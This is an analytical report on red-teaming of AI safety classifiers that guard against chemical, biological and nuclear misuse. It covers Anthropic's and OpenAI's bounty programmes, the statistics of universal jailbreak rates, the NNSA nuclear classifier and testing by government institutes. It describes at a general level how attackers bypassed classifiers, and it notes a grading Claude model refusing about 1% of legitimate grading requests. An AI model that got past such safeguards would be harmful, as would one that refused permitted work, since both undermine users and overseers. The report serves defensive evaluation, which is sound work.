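Sharma and colleagues also used the best participant's result of six out of ten to estimate how much the classifiers would hinder a long technical project. They assumed a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step and only partial information otherwise. The chance of getting a detailed answer at every step is then $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%, for ten steps and about 0.004% for 20. The team calls the model illustrative, and its results depend heavily on the assumption that steps are independent. If the training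 data left out a whole subject, the classifier might fail at every step that involved it.

### The public demonstration of February 2025

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to break classifiers that covered chemical weapons. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions. 13,960 people tried, but Anthropic bases its main figures on the 339 who passed at least the first question. Those 339 had more than 300,000 chats with the system and spent about 3,700 hours on it.

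Nobody answered all eight questions in the first five days. Four entrants did so on the sixth and seventh days, and one of them had a universal jailbreak. Anthropic judged a second attack borderline because it needed substantial changes for some questions. It paid the four winners a total of $55,000.

Chance could explain the apparent contradiction between the two results. If one in 339 participants can find a universal jailbreak, a group of 183 will find none about 58% of the time. Basing the calculation on hours instead of participants gives about 28%. The absence of a universal jailbreak in the first programme is therefore weak evidence that its classifiers were stronger, even though they were much stricter.

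The demonstration also made attacks easier in two ways. Participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker could find out only by trying to follow the answer. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have retrained them or investigated accounts that kept triggering them.

The grader, a Claude model, sometimes refused to grade submissions, a problem also familiar from synthetic data generation. It refused about 1% of submissions overall and 10% for one question. Anthropic calculates that a corrected grader would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of submissions, and most of the affected participants submitted again.

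The strategies Anthropic lists as most successful all concern how to present a request. This suggests that wider augmentation might have helped more than new categories. But participants did not choose the subjects, so the demonstration could not have shown much about missing categories.

### Four later systems

Cunningham and colleagues report red teaming four systems, testing each with eight CBRN questions. They count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it elicits answers to more than five questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. In the table, a universal jailbreak elicits answers to all eight at that level of detail.

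| System | Red-teaming queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Universal jailbreaks in the programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 4 |
| One exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 1 |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0 |

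In its summary, Anthropic reports more than 1,700 hours of red teaming for the final system and says its rate of successful attacks is the lowest of any approach the company has tested. The measured rate is indeed the lowest, but the rates are based on very few vulnerabilities. If the first and last systems in the table were equally vulnerable, the last would still compare this well about 15% of the time. There is stronger evidence that the newer designs are better as a group. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design, and a difference that large would arise by chance a little less than 5% of the time. But even this calculation treats queries as independent, and one skilled participant may send thousands.

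The test conditions also changed. The systems guarded different Claude models, and the team replaced four of the eight questions before testing the last two systems. It also raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave participants practice questions with their rubrics. The higher reward and the practice questions should have helped the attackers, so the comparison may understate the improvement.

A zero in the last column means only that the programme's participants found no universal jailbreak. Experts outside the programme found some for the third system, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

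Replacing separate classifiers with an exchange classifier roughly halved the vulnerability rate. Both systems used the same kind of synthetic data, so the improvement, if real, probably came mostly from giving one classifier both the request and the answer. Some attacks on the older system apparently worked because each classifier received too little of the exchange, and more training examples would have done little to stop them.

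An attack that gets past the classifiers can also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks on Claude Opus 4 with questions from GPQA Diamond, a difficult science benchmark. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. A successful attacker may therefore receive a detailed answer that is wrong, and the rubrics don't measure correctness. But the gap between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a third that reduces accuracy less.

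### From a successful attack to new training data

After the public demonstration, Anthropic said it would use the findings in later versions. It has evidently trained classifiers on some red teamers' work, since Cunningham and colleagues had to leave those people's exchanges out of one of their tests. Whether a finding should change the training data depends on what went wrong:

| Cause of the failure | Repair | Change to the training data |
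|---|---|---|
| The constitution omits a kind of prohibited content | New category | New prohibited examples and permitted twins |
| The examples omit a disguise | New augmentation | Existing examples in a new form |
| The classifier can't see the whole exchange | New architecture | Perhaps none |
| The software shows text after a flag | Software fix | None |
| The grader overrates an answer | Better grading | None |

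Suppose a tester finds that the library's chatbot reveals who has booked its meeting rooms. The library's rule covers only borrowed books, so the constitution needs a new line about room bookings. The library also needs examples of permitted questions about bookings, or the classifier may start to block people who ask whether a room is free. Training only on the tester's exact wording would fix that one request but leave the rest of the subject uncovered.

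Anthropic and OpenAI have published examples of most of these repairs, but apparently none of a red teamer finding a missing category of weapons content. Companies might withhold such a finding because attackers could learn from it what an older classifier had missed. Red teamers are also unlikely to find a missing category in programmes with a fixed list of questions.

Once an attack has gone into the training data, it can't serve as an independent test, but it can still show whether an old weakness has come back. OpenAI used jailbreaks from earlier tests this way as part of testing the robustness of GPT-6 Astra itself.

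### The nuclear classifier

The NNSA had far more influence on Anthropic's nuclear classifier than bounty participants had on the CBRN ones, because its specialists supplied the list of risk indicators that the data was based on. According to Anthropic, the indicators distinguish worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic also used example prompts from the NNSA to generate synthetic test prompts of both kinds. After each round of testing, the NNSA checked the results and Anthropic refined the classifier. Neither side had to hand over classified information or users' conversations.

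An indicator can be useful without revealing the secret behind it. A librarian who knows that only one woman in the village borrows large-print books could tell a colleague to watch for questions about items that only one person uses. The colleague could write test questions from that advice without learning who the woman is. The questions would be somewhat less precise, because the colleague doesn't know which items are risky.

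According to FedScoop, the test had more than 300 synthetic prompts. With its recall of 94.8% and no false positives, the classifier labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Anthropic doesn't say how many prompts were worrying, but the share $\pi$ follows from these figures, because every error was a miss:

$$\pi = \frac{1-0.962}{1-0.948} \approx 0.73$$

With exactly 300 prompts, the results would look roughly like this:

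| Type of prompt | Number | Errors | 95% range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worrying | 219 | 11 missed | Recall of 91% to 97% |
| Harmless | 81 | None flagged | False-positive rate of 0% to 3.6% |

The recall figure is fairly precise for prompts of this kind. The false positive rate is less certain. The classifier flagged none of the 81 harmless prompts, but a classifier that flags one harmless nuclear conversation in 100 would still have about a 44% chance of doing the same. Anthropic doesn't say whether it wrote new prompts after the last revision. If the final score came from prompts that had guided the revisions, it is probably too high.

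If Anthropic also trained the classifier on synthetic prompts, as Axios reports, the training and test prompts came from the same indicators and would share any gaps in them. The NNSA's check gives good reason to trust the labels, more than most synthetic datasets offer. It is weaker evidence of coverage, because the agency checked prompts that Anthropic had generated. The NNSA knows what it left off the list of indicators, so it could test the classifier on those subjects in its own secure environment and publish only a broad result. Anthropic doesn't mention such a test in its account.

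Anthropic then ran the classifier experimentally on a percentage of Claude traffic. It raised false alarms about events in the Middle East, but it also flagged deliberately worrying prompts that some of Anthropic's own red teamers sent during routine testing, without knowing about the classifier. These prompts presumably didn't come from the NNSA's list, so they are a better test of the training data than the synthetic set. However, Anthropic doesn't say how many there were, and prompts written to cause concern are probably easier to recognise than a careful specialist's question.

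### What government testers found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test advanced AI systems. Anthropic and OpenAI gave them much more access than bounty participants get.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests of several versions of its classifiers, before and after release. The testers had access to prototypes, models with no safeguards, models with all safeguards, and the classifiers' scores. They found several universal jailbreaks. Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses and improved its detection of disguised content. It restructured the safeguards in response to one jailbreak because a patch would have fixed only that attack.

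Anthropic also gave the testers detailed content rules, including specific prohibited requests. Government specialists could therefore have compared the rules with their own knowledge of what is dangerous, which bounty participants could not do. But the findings Anthropic describes all concern ways to bypass the classifiers, and it doesn't mention giving the testers any training examples. Its account supports the view that determined experts can defeat a system that hundreds of other people could not, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the categories are complete.

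According to *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (OpenAI, 2025), UK AISI began testing OpenAI's biology safeguards in May 2025, including those for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. AISI's team combined red teamers with biosecurity experts. OpenAI gave them its internal rules on biological misuse and let them read its monitor models' reasoning. It also switched off account bans so that testing could continue.

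AISI sent more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led to software fixes, some to changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies, and some to "focused training" of the classifiers. OpenAI therefore thought training could fix at least some of the weaknesses. OpenAI doesn't say whether the new training examples were synthetic, or whether they added new content or only new ways to disguise existing content.

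According to OpenAI, AISI thought the safeguards became substantially stronger during the work. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and triggered so many flags that an ordinary user would probably have been banned before finding one. Much of that protection comes from monitoring accounts over time, and AISI found attacks that got past the classifiers themselves.

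In its published work with OpenAI in 2025, CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. These findings provide no evidence about the biology classifiers.

OpenAI mentions more than 5,000 hours of other testing of its biology safeguards across three campaigns. In a separate post on its preparations in biology, OpenAI says trainers with master's degrees and doctorates in the subject helped write and check its evaluation data. Specialist evaluation data makes a measured score more believable, but it improves the training examples only if the developer acts on the mistakes it reveals.

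AISI agrees with the companies that safeguards have improved. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that the best-protected models now require longer and more sophisticated attacks for some kinds of harmful request. Computer Weekly reports that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several model generations. Even so, AISI found one in every system it tested, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. AISI attributes most of the variation between systems to how much effort companies put into building, testing and deploying their defences. Training data is part of that effort, but the published findings don't separate it from the rest.

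### Tests in 2026

Few public results on CBRN classifiers are available from 2026. AISI's blog lists many tests of cyber capabilities that year, but none presented as a test of a CBRN classifier. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. AISI says it can't publish the full scope of its methods because the work is sensitive, so it may have tested CBRN classifiers without announcing it.

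Outside biosecurity groups have published more about what models can do than about what classifiers catch. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the OpenAI model scored higher than any model its specialists had tested before on three of their four knowledge benchmarks. This matters indirectly for training data. If an older model wrote a classifier's training examples, the newer model that the classifier guards may be able to give dangerous answers that the older one didn't know, and the examples will include nothing like them. Developers could regenerate part of the training data whenever a more knowledgeable model becomes available, then have specialists check what has changed.

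OpenAI also opened a bounty for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.5's biology safeguards. Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026) lists a testing period of 28 April to 27 July and a top reward of $25,000 for a single prompt that gets answers to all five of the challenge's questions without triggering moderation. OpenAI does not appear to have published the results. Even if it had, five questions would cover a very small part of what a biology classifier has to recognise.
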